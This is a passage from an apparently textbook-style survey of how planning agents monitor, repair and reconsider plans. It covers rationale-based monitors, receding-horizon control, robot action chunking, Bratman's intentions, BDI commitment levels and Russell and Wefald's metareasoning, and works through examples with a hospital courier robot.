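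Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, proposed monitoring the facts behind the planner's decisions. They were mainly concerned with changes during planning, which can take days for a large military operation. Their method sets up two types of monitor as the plan grows. *Plan-based* monitors track facts that the current plan depends on, such as the main route being open. *Alternative-based* monitors track facts that led the planner to reject an alternative, such as the lift being out of order. The agent ignores all other changes.

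When a monitored fact changes, the planner can respond in three ways. It can add steps, for example if the goal is to collect every sample from a ward and a third one turns up. It can cut steps that have become unnecessary. Or it can jump back to an earlier decision and develop the alternative it rejected. A jump is the only option when the plan depends on something the planner cannot bring about, such as clear weather for landing a helicopter.

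Veloso and colleagues built the method into a planner called Prodigy and tested it on artificial problems with solutions of up to 30 steps. In one test, they made two facts true during planning, which made a shorter plan possible. With monitors, the planner detected the change and finished sooner than it did without them, although it saved less time when the change came after 20 planning steps than after 10. In a second test, they removed a fact that the planner could not restore. The planner with monitors switched to a working alternative, while the planner without them produced a plan that would have failed.

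The experiments, which Veloso and colleagues called preliminary, show that the monitors work when a relevant change occurs. They provide less evidence about the resources needed to watch many rejected alternatives, because sensing required few resources in such small problems. The system also did not decide whether a change was worth responding to, which Veloso and colleagues left for later work. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* gives the example of a traffic jam on a stretch of road that a driver will not reach for several hours. The jam makes the plan unworkable for now, but it may well clear before the driver gets there. Checking also uses resources, so the best policy depends on the resources that monitoring and replanning require and what they are likely to gain.

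### Repairing a plan or starting again

Once an agent decides that its plan no longer works, it can repair the plan or make a new one from scratch. Fikes and colleagues found that repair was typically enough, because when PLANEX had to call STRIPS, a short sequence of actions would usually bring the robot back to a point from which it could finish the old plan. STRIPS had stored that plan as one large action, so it could often attach the new steps to whatever part was still usable. SIPE likewise did its replanning inside the planner, where it could use the recorded reasons for each step.

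To repair a plan, the agent searches for a few steps instead of a whole plan, but the shortest way back to the old plan may not be the shortest way to the goal. Suppose the courier reaches the shut fire door at 10:03, with seven minutes of the main route left beyond it. A loop through the basement leads to the other side of the door in eight minutes. The repaired route would take 15 minutes, while a new plan would find the 12-minute detour. If repair takes ten seconds and full planning takes four minutes, the repaired plan still gets the sample to the laboratory first, at about 10:18 instead of 10:19. If full planning took less than three minutes, the new plan would get it there sooner.

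Repair also preserves arrangements other people have made around the old plan, such as a porter waiting to hold a lift. But a plan that an agent has patched several times may be much longer than a fresh one, even though each patch was short.

### Replanning only when an update matters

Planners built on language models face the same problem, because the prompt's description of the world can go out of date. In *ADM-Planner*, Xiao, Ji and Feroskhan (2026) studied a mobile robot that collects drinks containers and takes each one to the right station, while a drone overhead reports where containers are. Their system keeps one current record for each container, which gives its position, its status and the reliability of the information. When the robot needs a plan, the language model receives the map, the rules and a limited number of these records, and returns a sequence of skills such as "navigate",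 "grasp" and "deliver". A separate program checks the sequence and carries out one skill at a time.

The system compares C, the set of recorded entries that have just changed, with D, the set of entries that the remaining plan uses. The robot asks for a new plan if the two sets share an entry (C ∩ D is not empty), if a skill fails, or if the plan runs out. For example, the robot replans if someone moves the container it is driving towards. If the drone spots a different container elsewhere, the robot records it and keeps going.

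In Veloso and colleagues' terms, this rule uses plan-based monitors but not alternative-based ones. A robot following it could drive past a newly discovered container on its way to a distant one, because the new container is not in its plan.

Xiao and colleagues compared five kinds of memory in a simple grid simulation, with 100 runs of each at three levels of difficulty. The hardest setting had 14 containers, some of which moved during the run, and reports could be late or false. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the robot completed the whole task.

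| Memory | 6 containers | 10 containers | 14 containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 17 | 11 |
| Fixed description from the start | 100 | 84 | 62 |
| All updates, unfiltered | 100 | 96 | 97 |
| ADM-Planner | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Perfect information | 100 | 98 | 100 |

With 14 containers, ADM-Planner succeeded in every run, while the condition with a fixed description succeeded in only 62 per cent. To isolate the effect of memory, Xiao and colleagues replaced the language model in this test with a simple rule that chose a near and reliably reported container. The result is strong evidence for keeping the description current. The evidence for the replanning rule is weak, because none of the five conditions combined ADM-Planner's memory with replanning after every update. ADM-Planner's three-point lead over unfiltered updates could easily be chance. Its clearer advantage over them was that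 it needed only about a twenty-fourth as much context.

In six further runs with a real language model, GPT-5 Mini, the robot completed every mission with either filtered or unfiltered updates, and filtering reduced the average number of model calls from seven to six. In a more realistic physics simulation, the robot succeeded in all 20 runs with ADM-Planner and in 10 of 20 with the fixed description. A physical robot also completed indoor and outdoor missions, knowing about only one of five containers at the start. Xiao and colleagues present those missions as evidence that the system is feasible, not as a measure of its success rate.

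### Receding-horizon control

An agent can also replan on a schedule, whether or not it has noticed a change. In receding-horizon control, it observes the world, plans H steps ahead, executes the first s steps, and repeats. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) calls H the prediction horizon and s the execution horizon, where s can be at most H. The agent discards any remaining steps, but planning them is still useful because they influence the choice of the first ones.

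A longer prediction horizon lets the agent take later consequences into account. Suppose the courier can turn left into a corridor that is one minute shorter but ends at a lift with a six-minute queue. It will turn left if it plans three minutes ahead, but not if it plans ten minutes ahead. A longer horizon also takes more computation, which can grow very quickly with H, and the later steps depend on predictions that are less likely to come true.

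A longer execution horizon means planning less often. Suppose the courier has ten minutes of driving to do and must stop for 20 seconds each time it plans. It spends 200 seconds planning if it plans once for every minute of driving, but only 40 if it plans once for every five. However, a robot that plans every five minutes may take almost five minutes to act on news of a closed corridor. If the robot instead keeps moving while it plans, with an execution horizon of s steps and a planning time of d steps, it may take up to s + d steps to respond to a change.

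Frequent replanning can also make behaviour inconsistent. If two routes are about equally good, the agent may choose one now and the other a moment later, like the agent in Jonsson and Backstrom's example that kept flipping a switch and never turned on the lamp. Model predictive control, the form of this method engineers use most, reduces the problem by starting each search from the previous plan. Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bidirectional Decoding* that it can often replan after every action because it has an explicit model of how the system moves and a formula for what counts as a good outcome.

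### When to interrupt a multi-step action

If an agent has already estimated the value of its choices, it can reconsider at every step without making a new plan. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that does this never does worse on average. Their result concerns *options*, which are actions that last for several steps. An option specifies the states in which the agent can start it, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for when it ends. "Drive to the laboratory by the main route" could be an option for the courier.

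Let μ be a policy for choosing among options, under which the agent always finishes an option before choosing another. Two values matter when the agent is in state s, partway through option o:

- Q(s, o) is the expected total reward from continuing o to its end and then following μ.
- V(s) = Σ μ(s, q) Q(s, q) is the expected total reward from choosing afresh now. The sum runs over the available options q, and μ(s, q) is the probability that μ chooses q.

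The interruption rule is to drop o whenever Q(s, o) < V(s). According to the theorem, following this rule never lowers the agent's expected return from any state, and raises it from any state where the agent has some chance of reaching such an interruption.

The proof starts with an agent that may interrupt only its first option and must finish every option it starts after that. Until it interrupts, it behaves just like an agent that never interrupts. When it interrupts, its expected reward rises from Q(s, o) to V(s), so being allowed to interrupt cannot lower its expected return. The same argument applies to the second option, the third, and so on, which gives the result for an agent that can always interrupt.

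Suppose a courier robot at the ward can take the main route or a detour, and each minute of travel has a reward of −1. The main route takes ten minutes, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the robot will find the fire door shut three minutes along. If it is committed to the main route, it then waits 20 minutes on average for the door to open. The expected time is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 minutes. The detour always takes 15 minutes from the ward, so the robot chooses the main route, with a value of −14.

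At the shut door, continuing has a value of −27, because the robot would wait 20 minutes and then drive for seven. The detour takes 12 minutes from there, so choosing again has a value of −12 and the robot should interrupt. Interrupting reduces its expected time from the ward to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (3 + 12) = 11 minutes. The robot saves three minutes on average without computing any new values.

The rule can also lead an agent to persist. In the earlier teleo-reactive example, when staff reopened the door at 10:06, continuing on the detour had a value of −9 and turning back had −10, so under this rule the robot would have stayed on the detour.

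The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The values must be accurate for the world the agent is in. If staff usually reopen the door within two minutes and the robot's estimate of 20 is wrong, waiting would take nine minutes on average, and the robot loses three by taking the detour. Event probabilities must also be unchanged since the agent computed the values. The theorem covers a door that may shut with a known probability, but not a hospital that has since changed its layout. Finally, switching must take no extra time. If dropping the main route means spending 16 minutes rearranging lifts and porters, the detour takes 28 minutes in total and the robot should wait. A designer can include switching time in the model, but comparing Q and V alone leaves it out. The comparison also omits the time it takes to make, although Sutton and colleagues note that this is usually tiny compared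 with the work of computing the values.

Sutton and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a simulated agent that crossed an open area using seven options, each of which took it to a different landmark. When the agent had to reach each landmark before choosing the next, its best route took 600 steps. With interruption, it cut the corners and took 474. The best possible route took 425, so interruption achieved most of the available improvement. In a second example, the agent had to move a weight to a target and bring it to rest there, using one option that stopped it halfway and another that took it the rest of the way. Interruption removed the unnecessary stop and reduced the time from more than 200 steps to 121. Nothing unexpected happened in either example, and the gain came from abandoning intermediate goals that no longer served a purpose.

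### Robot policies that output several actions at once

Many robots now learn from human demonstrations, and the policies they learn often output a *chunk* of future actions instead of one action at a time. The robot executes some or all of the chunk before the policy generates another. This is a form of receding-horizon control, but the robot often executes much more of each plan than in model predictive control, with 8 actions in some systems and 50 or more in others. Researchers have reported conflicting results on long execution horizons, which helped in some laboratory tasks but did harm under more realistic conditions.

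Liu and colleagues explained the conflict in terms of what the robot can observe. A person giving a demonstration follows a strategy, such as going round an obstacle on the left, that is not visible in any single camera image. If a policy receives only the last few images, they may not be enough to identify the strategy it is following. Executing a long chunk keeps the robot on one strategy but makes it act on old observations.

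They expressed the trade-off as an inequality. Let Δ be the error of a policy with a longer execution horizon minus the error of one with a shorter horizon, where error means deviation from the demonstrator. Simplifying their notation:

α_recent − ε_earlier (1 − p_earlier) ≤ Δ ≤ ε_recent (1 − p_recent) − α_earlier

Here α_recent is the value of the recent observations that only the short-horizon policy has, and α_earlier is the value of the older information that only the long-horizon policy has. Each ε is the largest error that a wrong guess about the missing information could cause, and each p reflects how likely the policy is to guess correctly. In a predictable world, p_recent is close to 1, so the upper bound falls below zero and the longer horizon performs better. When the world is noisy and old strategies matter little, the lower bound rises above zero and the shorter horizon performs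 better.

They tested this in a very simple simulation. A demonstrator moved along a line of eleven positions and paused in the middle, and a learner had to reproduce the pauses. Noise was the probability that a forward move failed. The table shows how much the learner's pauses differed from the demonstrator's, so lower values are better.

| Actions per plan | No noise | Noise 0.2 | Noise 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
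| 1 | 4.03 | 1.43 | **0.36** |
| 3 | 2.07 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.54 | **0.39** | 0.59 |
| 7 | 1.06 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 10 | **0.00** | 1.32 | 1.11 |

No single horizon was best at all three noise levels, so Liu and colleagues looked for a way to replan after every action without losing consistency. In their method, Bidirectional Decoding, the policy generates a batch of possible chunks at every step, 16 in most of the simulations. The robot favours chunks close to the one it chose at the previous step, giving less weight to later actions. It also favours chunks that resemble the output of a well-trained version of the policy and differ from that of a poorly trained version. It then executes only the first action of the chosen chunk.

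Across seven simulated tasks, the method outperformed ordinary replanning after every action by a relative 32 per cent. A separate test compared both ways of executing a chunk at different noise levels, using a simulated robot that pushed a T-shaped block into place. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Method | No noise | Noise 1.0 | Noise 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, execute the chunk | 64.0 | 26.9 | 13.0 |
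| Ordinary sampling, replan after each action | 48.9 | 38.3 | 29.5 |
| Bidirectional Decoding, execute the chunk | 66.1 | 31.4 | 16.0 |
| Bidirectional Decoding, replan after each action | 54.4 | 45.3 | 31.7 |

Bidirectional Decoding helped in every case reported, but it did not remove the trade-off between executing a chunk of actions and replanning after each one. Without noise, executing the chunk was still about 12 points better. Choosing among many chunks also roughly doubled the computing time. When a real robot had to pick up a cup that someone was pulling away on a string, Bidirectional Decoding succeeded at least twice as often as the alternatives, over 20 attempts with each method.

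Liu and colleagues' analysis did not include the time the policy takes to produce a chunk. Black and colleagues focused on this delay. They used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Each chunk contains 50 actions and covers one second. With their method, computing a chunk and sending it over a local network took about six action steps, or 120 milliseconds. With that delay, a robot that executed 25 actions from each chunk could take up to 620 milliseconds to respond to a change.

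The robot can stop and wait for each chunk, but this wastes time and makes its movements jerky. If it keeps moving, the new chunk may not fit the movement already under way. Black and colleagues give the example of an arm that is passing above an obstacle when a new chunk arrives that goes below it. Either path is valid on its own, but suddenly switching between them is not. Averaging the two can be worse, since the resulting path may lead straight into the obstacle. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) also attributes jerky motion to switches between two valid continuations at the boundary between chunks.

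A robot using real-time chunking will execute the next few actions of its old chunk whatever happens, because the new chunk will not be ready in time. The method treats these actions as fixed and generates the rest of the new chunk to follow on from them, much as an image model fills in a missing part of a picture. The actions after those in the old chunk also guide the new one, but their influence falls steadily to zero, so the robot can still change course in response to what it sees. The last part of the new chunk extends beyond the old one and is unconstrained.

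Black and colleagues first tested the method on 12 simulated tasks that involved throwing, catching and balancing. It performed better under delay than Bidirectional Decoding and the other methods, and its lead grew as the delay increased. It also performed better when it replanned more often, which suggests that its chunks fitted together well enough for the robot to benefit from fresh observations.

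They then ran 480 trials on real two-armed robots across six tasks, including folding shirts, plugging in network cables and lighting a candle with a match. Real-time chunking completed the most work per unit of time at every delay, and its lead was statistically significant when they added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay. Its performance did not fall with the added delay, while the performance of a robot that paused between chunks fell steadily. At the added delays, two versions of the averaging method shook the robot so much that they triggered its safety stop.

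Part of the advantage was that the robot did not have to pause, but it also completed tasks faster when Black and colleagues excluded the pauses. On most tasks, the robot often reached a similar final score even with pauses, because it could try again after a mistake. The difference was large for lighting the candle, where the robot had only one attempt. All three authors worked for Physical Intelligence, which developed π0.5. They compared their method with Bidirectional Decoding only in simulation.

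## Commitment: how intentions limit what an agent responds to

Most changes in a busy environment do not disrupt an agent's plan. They create new options, such as collecting another sample, and weighing each one takes time. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that people cope with this by forming intentions. An intention is a goal or plan that an agent has chosen and keeps until there is reason to drop it. Intentions are useful to a reasoner with limited time partly because they remove other options from consideration.

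*Practical Reasoning Agents* (Payne, 2013) quotes a passage in which Bratman contrasts intentions with desires. Bratman's desire to play basketball this afternoon has to compete with his other desires, but once he intends to play, "the matter is settled". He normally stops weighing the pros and cons, and when the afternoon comes, he plays.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) turned this theory into a design for an artificial agent. In this design, a plan gives the agent a specific problem to work on. Once the hospital courier intends to deliver a sample by 10:30, it needs a route, and it can think about routes instead of everything it might do that morning. The plan also rules out options that conflict with it. The agent can usually assume that the plan will succeed, so the courier can choose its next job expecting to be at the laboratory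 by 10:30.

An agent gets these benefits only if its plans are fairly stable, because constantly reconsidering them would bring back all the reasoning they were meant to save. Bratman and colleagues also thought that plans should be partial, since details fixed far in advance often turn out to be useless. An agent can leave some periods open, or settle on an end and choose the means later. The more detailed a plan is, the more options it rules out. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy the book, because one could use a credit card.

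### The filter and the override

In Bratman and colleagues' design, a *means-end reasoner* proposes ways of carrying out existing plans, and an *opportunity analyser* proposes options in response to changes in the environment. A *compatibility filter* then checks whether the agent could carry out each option alongside its existing plans. Compatible options go on to deliberation, where the agent weighs them against each other and forms new intentions.

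Suppose the courier leaves a ward at 10:00 with a sample due at 10:30, and expects to reach the laboratory at 10:10. At 10:04, staff on Ward 6 radio to report an urgent sample, due at 10:45. Ward 6 is 12 minutes from the robot and 16 minutes from the laboratory. The courier could turn round at once or go to Ward 6 after its delivery. Turning round conflicts with the drive to the laboratory, so the filter removes that option. Going afterwards fits into the time the plan leaves open, so the filter keeps it. The robot delivers the first sample at 10:10, reaches Ward 6 at 10:26 and returns at 10:42, with both samples on time. If it had turned round at once, both samples would have arrived at 10:32, too late for the first one.

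The filter gave a good result in this case, but without comparing the two options. If the urgent sample had been due at 10:35, the filter would still have removed the only option that would have delivered it on time. Bratman and colleagues therefore added a *filter override*, a set of conditions under which an incompatible option gets through anyway. The courier's override might let through any request that a ward describes as life-threatening. The agent then weighs the new option against the intention it conflicts with, and may still keep the old intention.

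Filtering saves effort only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggested checking for conflicts of time and place, which fast algorithms can do for an important class of cases. They accepted that a fast filter might be "leaky", letting through some incompatible options, or "clogged", blocking some compatible ones.

The override has to be fast too, which limits its accuracy. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* points out that an override that always predicted the outcome of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary. The paper proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is valuable enough in one respect, chosen so that checking it takes almost no computation. For the courier, this could be the urgency code on a request.

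### When it pays to reconsider

Bratman and colleagues used an imagined repair robot, Rosie, to show how filtering can go right or wrong. Rosie sets out to fix a video display by replacing its picture tube, and brings a new tube along. On arrival, it finds another option that conflicts with this plan. Bratman and colleagues called the robot *cautious* if the override makes it reconsider and *bold* if it carries on. They applied these words to single occasions, whereas later researchers use them for agents that nearly always reconsider or nearly always carry on.

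| What Rosie finds | Does Rosie reconsider? | What deliberation does, or would have done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast off | Yes | Rosie turns the contrast up and saves a tube | Caution pays |
| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes | Rosie switches to repair, but the decision takes more time than it is worth | Caution does not pay |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Rosie keeps its original plan | Caution does not pay |
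| There is a spare tube of an inferior type | No | Rosie would have kept its original plan | Boldness pays |
| There is a slightly better spare tube, and comparing the two is easy | No | Rosie would have switched, with little time lost | Boldness does not pay |
| There is a slightly better spare tube, but comparing the two would delay important work | No | Rosie would have switched, but the delay would have outweighed the gain | Boldness pays |

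In the last case, Rosie installs the worse tube even though it knows about the better one and would have preferred it after deliberating. Bratman and colleagues did not consider this a design fault, because deliberating and then switching would have been worse overall than carrying on.

No designer can avoid all the bad cases, because a more sensitive override leads to more wasted deliberation and a less sensitive one to more missed opportunities. If tubes are expensive, it makes sense for Rosie to reconsider whenever it might avoid using one, even though this will sometimes waste time. If one new tube is much like another, it makes sense to ignore spare tubes, even though Rosie will occasionally miss a better one. Bratman and colleagues suggested that an agent might eventually adjust the override itself if it noticed too many mistakes of one kind. They did not build or test the design in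 this paper, but later researchers measured the effects of boldness and caution in simulated worlds.

### Persistent goals

The filter controls which new options can challenge an intention. An agent also needs to know when to give up an intention that nothing is challenging. Cohen and Levesque illustrated this problem with a story, which Payne also quotes, about a household robot called Willie. Willie agrees to fetch a beer but never brings it, because it decides to do something else. The manufacturer then makes Willie more committed. The robot's owner asks for a beer, hears which brand it is and says "Never mind", but Willie brings it anyway.

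Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), specified an agent's commitment by the conditions under which it may drop a goal. Their central definition is of a *persistent goal*. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate it in a form equivalent to this:

P-GOAL(x, p) ≡ GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

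Here x is the agent and p is what it wants to bring about. GOAL and BEL stand for the agent's goals and beliefs. LATER p means that p is false now but will be true at some point, and □¬p means that p is false from now on. BEFORE(a, b) means that if b ever becomes true, a becomes true first.

In words, the agent has the goal that p will become true, believes that p is not true yet, and will not drop the goal until it believes that p is either true or impossible. If p is "the laboratory has the sample", the courier cannot drop the delivery for a more attractive job. The conditions refer to the agent's beliefs, so the courier could also drop the goal if a faulty sensor led it to believe that it had handed over the sample.

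Willie's second mistake needs another condition. When the owner says "Never mind", the beer has not arrived and fetching it is still possible, so an agent with a simple persistent goal has to carry on. A *relativised* persistent goal includes a reason q for having the goal. In the version that Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give, the agent keeps the goal until

BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q).

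If q is "the doctor wants this test", the courier can drop the delivery when the doctor cancels the test. The same clause could allow a person to stop an agent. The reason, q, can also be another of the agent's goals. The courier might have the goal of reaching the lift only because it has the goal of delivering the sample, and would then drop the goal of reaching the lift once the laboratory had the sample.

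When an agent drops a goal, other agents may still be relying on it to pursue that goal. Levesque and colleagues therefore defined joint commitments, under which an agent that privately discovers that a shared goal is achieved or impossible must try to make sure the others know. If the courier and a porter have jointly committed to a handover at the lift and the courier breaks the sample, it must try to make sure the porter knows that the handover is now impossible.

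### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) described several levels of commitment in one logic. "BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention. Their logic represents the future as a tree whose branches are the courses of action open to the agent. Something is *optional* if it happens on at least one branch and *inevitable* if it happens on all of them. In the formulas below, φ is what the agent intends to bring about, and ◇φ means that φ is true at some point. An agent that intends φ keeps its intention until the condition in the middle column is true.

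| Commitment | Keeps the intention until | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | The agent believes it has succeeded |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) | The agent believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) | The agent believes it has succeeded, or no longer has success as a goal |

Suppose the courier is on its way to the laboratory when the doctor cancels the test at 10:05, and at 10:08 the sample tube falls off the tray and breaks. An open-minded courier stops at 10:05, because it no longer has the delivery as a goal. A single-minded courier keeps driving until 10:08, when it can no longer deliver the sample. A blindly committed courier continues to the laboratory even after the tube breaks. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent can intend only what it believes possible, so the blindly committed courier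 must keep believing that it can deliver the sample.

An agent can combine these strategies. Rao and Georgeff were particularly interested in agents that are open-minded about ends but single-minded about means. Such a courier would stop when the doctor cancelled the test, but until then it would stay on its chosen route as long as that route remained possible, even if a faster one opened. They also noted that, if an agent's beliefs are true, single-minded commitment corresponds to Cohen and Levesque's simple persistent goal, and open-minded commitment to their relativised one. Cohen and Levesque called the simple kind fanatical commitment, whereas Payne's slides use "fanatical" for blind commitment.

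Neither theory connects commitment to action well. Rao and Georgeff assumed that every agent eventually gives up each intention. A blindly committed agent gives up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so they could prove that it will always come to believe this. But they acknowledged that this holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. Munindar Singh made a similar criticism of Cohen and Levesque's theory, which Creel and colleagues describe. If an agent eventually drops a goal, never comes to believe the goal is impossible and is always right about whether it has succeeded, the theory implies that the goal will come about even if the agent does nothing.

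Creel and colleagues responded by adding the assumption that agents do not put off acting forever. In another theorem, Rao and Georgeff proved that single-minded agents come to believe they have succeeded if they perform only intended actions and keep their relevant beliefs as they act. If their beliefs are true, they have in fact succeeded. But Rao and Georgeff expected agents to keep their beliefs in this way in a world "free of surprises", and a hospital is full of them. The definitions are therefore more useful for specifying when an agent should give up than for guaranteeing that it will succeed.

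### The belief-desire-intention loop

Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System, or PRS (1987), was the first working system of this type, according to *Planning Agents*. Ingrand and Georgeff (1990), in *Managing Deliberation and Reasoning in Real-Time AI Systems*, describe its four stores of information: the agent's beliefs, its current goals, a library of ready-made plans, and an *intention structure* that contains the plans it has chosen to carry out. An interpreter repeats the following cycle:

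1. New events change the agent's beliefs and goals.
2. These changes trigger plans in the library that apply to the situation.
3. The interpreter chooses one of these plans and adds it to the intention structure. A plan triggered by an outside event starts a new intention, while a plan for a subgoal becomes part of the intention that needed it.
4. The interpreter picks an intention and runs one step of it. The step may perform an action, set a new subgoal or add a belief.

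The interpreter checks for events after each step, so the agent can work through a long task and still notice changes quickly, as long as the steps are short. If a programmer wrote the courier's ten-minute drive as a single step and the interpreter waited for it to finish, the robot could not respond to the call from Ward 6 until it reached the laboratory.

Once PRS has chosen a plan for a goal, it stays committed to that plan unless the plan fails, even if a better one becomes available. Designers can change this with *metalevel plans*, which operate on the agent's own beliefs, goals and intentions. These can choose between applicable plans or reorder the intentions. Without them, PRS picks an applicable plan at random. Ingrand and Georgeff noted that an agent becomes more cautious if its metalevel plans run often and bolder if they run rarely. Metalevel plans also run one step at a time,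 so a new event can interrupt even a long deliberation.

AgentSpeak, a programming language that Rao introduced in 1996, gives a simplified version of this loop. A programmer writes each plan as a triggering event, a condition and a list of steps:

`+urgent(Ward) : free_tray <- !collect(Ward); !deliver(Ward).`

This means that when the agent learns of an urgent sample on a ward and has a free tray, it should collect the sample and then deliver it. The exclamation marks indicate subgoals. Each intention is a stack of partly completed plans. When a step sets a subgoal, the interpreter puts a plan for it on top of the stack. When that plan is finished, the interpreter removes it and returns to the plan below.

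At 10:04 the courier has one intention. "Deliver the sample" is at the bottom of the stack and "drive to the laboratory" is on top. The radio message from Ward 6 adds a belief, which triggers the plan above. The robot has a free tray, so the interpreter creates a second intention. What happens next depends on how it chooses between the two:

- **PRS's default** is to run the plan for a new event first. The courier turns round and brings both samples to the laboratory at 10:32, too late for the first.
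- **Taking turns** would mean running one step of each intention alternately. This can work for two software tasks, but the courier would drive a short way towards the laboratory, then a short way back towards Ward 6, and so on.
- **Comparing deadlines** with a metalevel plan puts the new intention second. The courier finishes the drive, removes that plan from the stack, hands over the sample at 10:10 and then leaves for Ward 6. It delivers the second sample at 10:42.

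The loop keeps both jobs in memory, but that alone does not prevent the indecision that commitment was supposed to stop. The designer also needs a sensible rule for choosing between intentions.

Many of these systems also implement persistent goals only partially. They treat a goal as an event that triggers a plan, and do not store a description of the state to be achieved. If a nurse takes the sample from Ward 6 to the laboratory herself, the courier will still drive to the ward unless the programmer has included a check. An agent that followed Cohen and Levesque's definition could drop the goal as soon as it learned that the laboratory had the sample.

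### Is it rational to keep an intention that is no longer best?

The main objection to commitment is that it can make an agent do something worse than it could have done. If turning round is now the better choice, it seems irrelevant that the courier decided otherwise four minutes ago. Sutton and colleagues' theorem about interrupting options assumes that the agent already knows the value of each choice, so it supports the objection less than it may seem to.

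An agent with limited resources often has to spend time to find out which choice is best. Suppose the courier robot gets 20 new options an hour and has to stop for one minute to consider each one. One of the 20 would save it eight minutes. If the robot considers them all, it spends 20 minutes to save eight. If it considers none, it saves nothing. An override that lets through four options an hour, and includes the useful one three times out of four, takes four minutes an hour and saves six on average, for a net gain of two. This policy is better than both extremes, even though the robot misses an eight-minute saving about once every four hours.

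The reply therefore justifies a policy for reconsidering, but not every decision that results from it. A similar problem arises in ethics, where J. J. C. Smart accused people of "rule worship" if they followed a generally useful rule even when breaking it would clearly be better. In an article on the stability of intention, Bratman tried to avoid the same charge by limiting his argument to cases where a person keeps an intention out of habit, without deliberating whether to reconsider. He thought this restricted view was right for reflective people, but conjectured that an unrestricted version might suit the design of artificial agents with limited resources.

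The restriction matters if the courier has already worked out that turning round is better, even counting the time and disruption of switching. The courier then has no need to deliberate further, so saving time is no longer a reason to keep the old plan. The reply is also weaker for agents that can deliberate very quickly. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* accepts that an agent with effectively unlimited computation for its task does not need a separate filter, but argues that many ordinary planning problems are too open-ended for this. Even a very fast agent may have another reason to keep its plans stable. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman argues that plans also help people organise their lives with others. A porter holding a lift for the courier, for example, needs to know that the courier will come.

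## Deciding when to reconsider a plan

A designer who wants an agent to keep its intentions most of the time must still specify when it should reconsider them. In Bratman and colleagues' design, this depends on the filter override, and the designer has to find a good setting for it. A more general approach is to estimate how much further deliberation would improve the agent's next action, and to deliberate only if that improvement outweighs the loss from the delay.

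### The value of deliberation

*Principles of Metareasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1991) treats a computation as an action that the agent can choose. At any moment the agent has a default action, which it will perform if it stops computing. It can perform that action immediately or run a computation first. The computation does not affect the outside world, so it is useful only if it leads the agent to replace the default action with a better one. The world also keeps changing while the computation runs.

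Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (2001), write the net value of a computation S as

V(S) = Δ(S) − TC(|S|).

Here Δ(S) is the expected improvement in the agent's action, |S| is the time the computation takes, and TC is the loss from delaying action by that long. The agent repeatedly runs the computation with the highest net value until none has a positive net value, then performs its default action. Their example is a chief executive who could cut spending today or first spend a week on a simulation, which might recommend closing factories instead. The simulation is worth running only if its likely result, acted on a week late, is better than cutting spending now.

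The expected improvement is

Δ(S) = E[max(u₁, …, uₙ)] − E[u_default],

where u₁ to uₙ are the values the agent will assign to its n possible actions after the computation, and u_default is the value it will then assign to its present default. The agent does not know these values yet, but it can estimate how likely each one is from records of similar computations.

Suppose the hospital courier robot is about to take route A, which takes 12 minutes. Its rough estimate for route B is 14 minutes. A more careful calculation has a 25 per cent chance of showing that B takes 5 minutes and a 75 per cent chance of showing that it takes 17. In the first case the robot would switch to B and save 7 minutes, and in the second it would stay on A and save nothing. The expected saving is 0.25 × 7 = 1.75 minutes. If the calculation takes one minute, the robot gains 45 seconds on average and should run it.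 If it takes two minutes, the robot should set off on A without it.

If the calculation could only show that route B takes between 13 and 15 minutes, it would be worthless, because the robot would take route A whatever the result. Under this rule, a more accurate estimate has value only if it might change what the agent does.

An agent can use the same rule to decide when to stop a computation that keeps improving its answer. Suppose a route planner shortens the courier's journey by three minutes in its first half-minute, by one minute in the next half-minute, and by 20 seconds in the half-minute after that. The robot should stop the planner after one minute, because the next 30 seconds of planning would save only 20 seconds of travel.

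Parsons, Wooldridge and their co-workers used a simpler standard. In *Robots with the Best of Intentions* (Parsons, Pettersson and colleagues, 1999), an agent is optimal if it deliberates exactly when doing so will change its intentions. The two standards differ when a change of intention brings only a small improvement. In one of Bratman and colleagues' cases, the repair robot Rosie switched to a slightly better plan but spent more time on the decision than the switch was worth. Deliberating was correct by the simpler standard but a mistake by Russell and Wefald's rule.

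Computing V(S) exactly is usually infeasible, because each computation may lead to others and the agent would have to consider every possible sequence. Russell and Wefald therefore simplified the problem by assuming that the agent considers only one computation at a time and values each one as if it had to act immediately afterwards.

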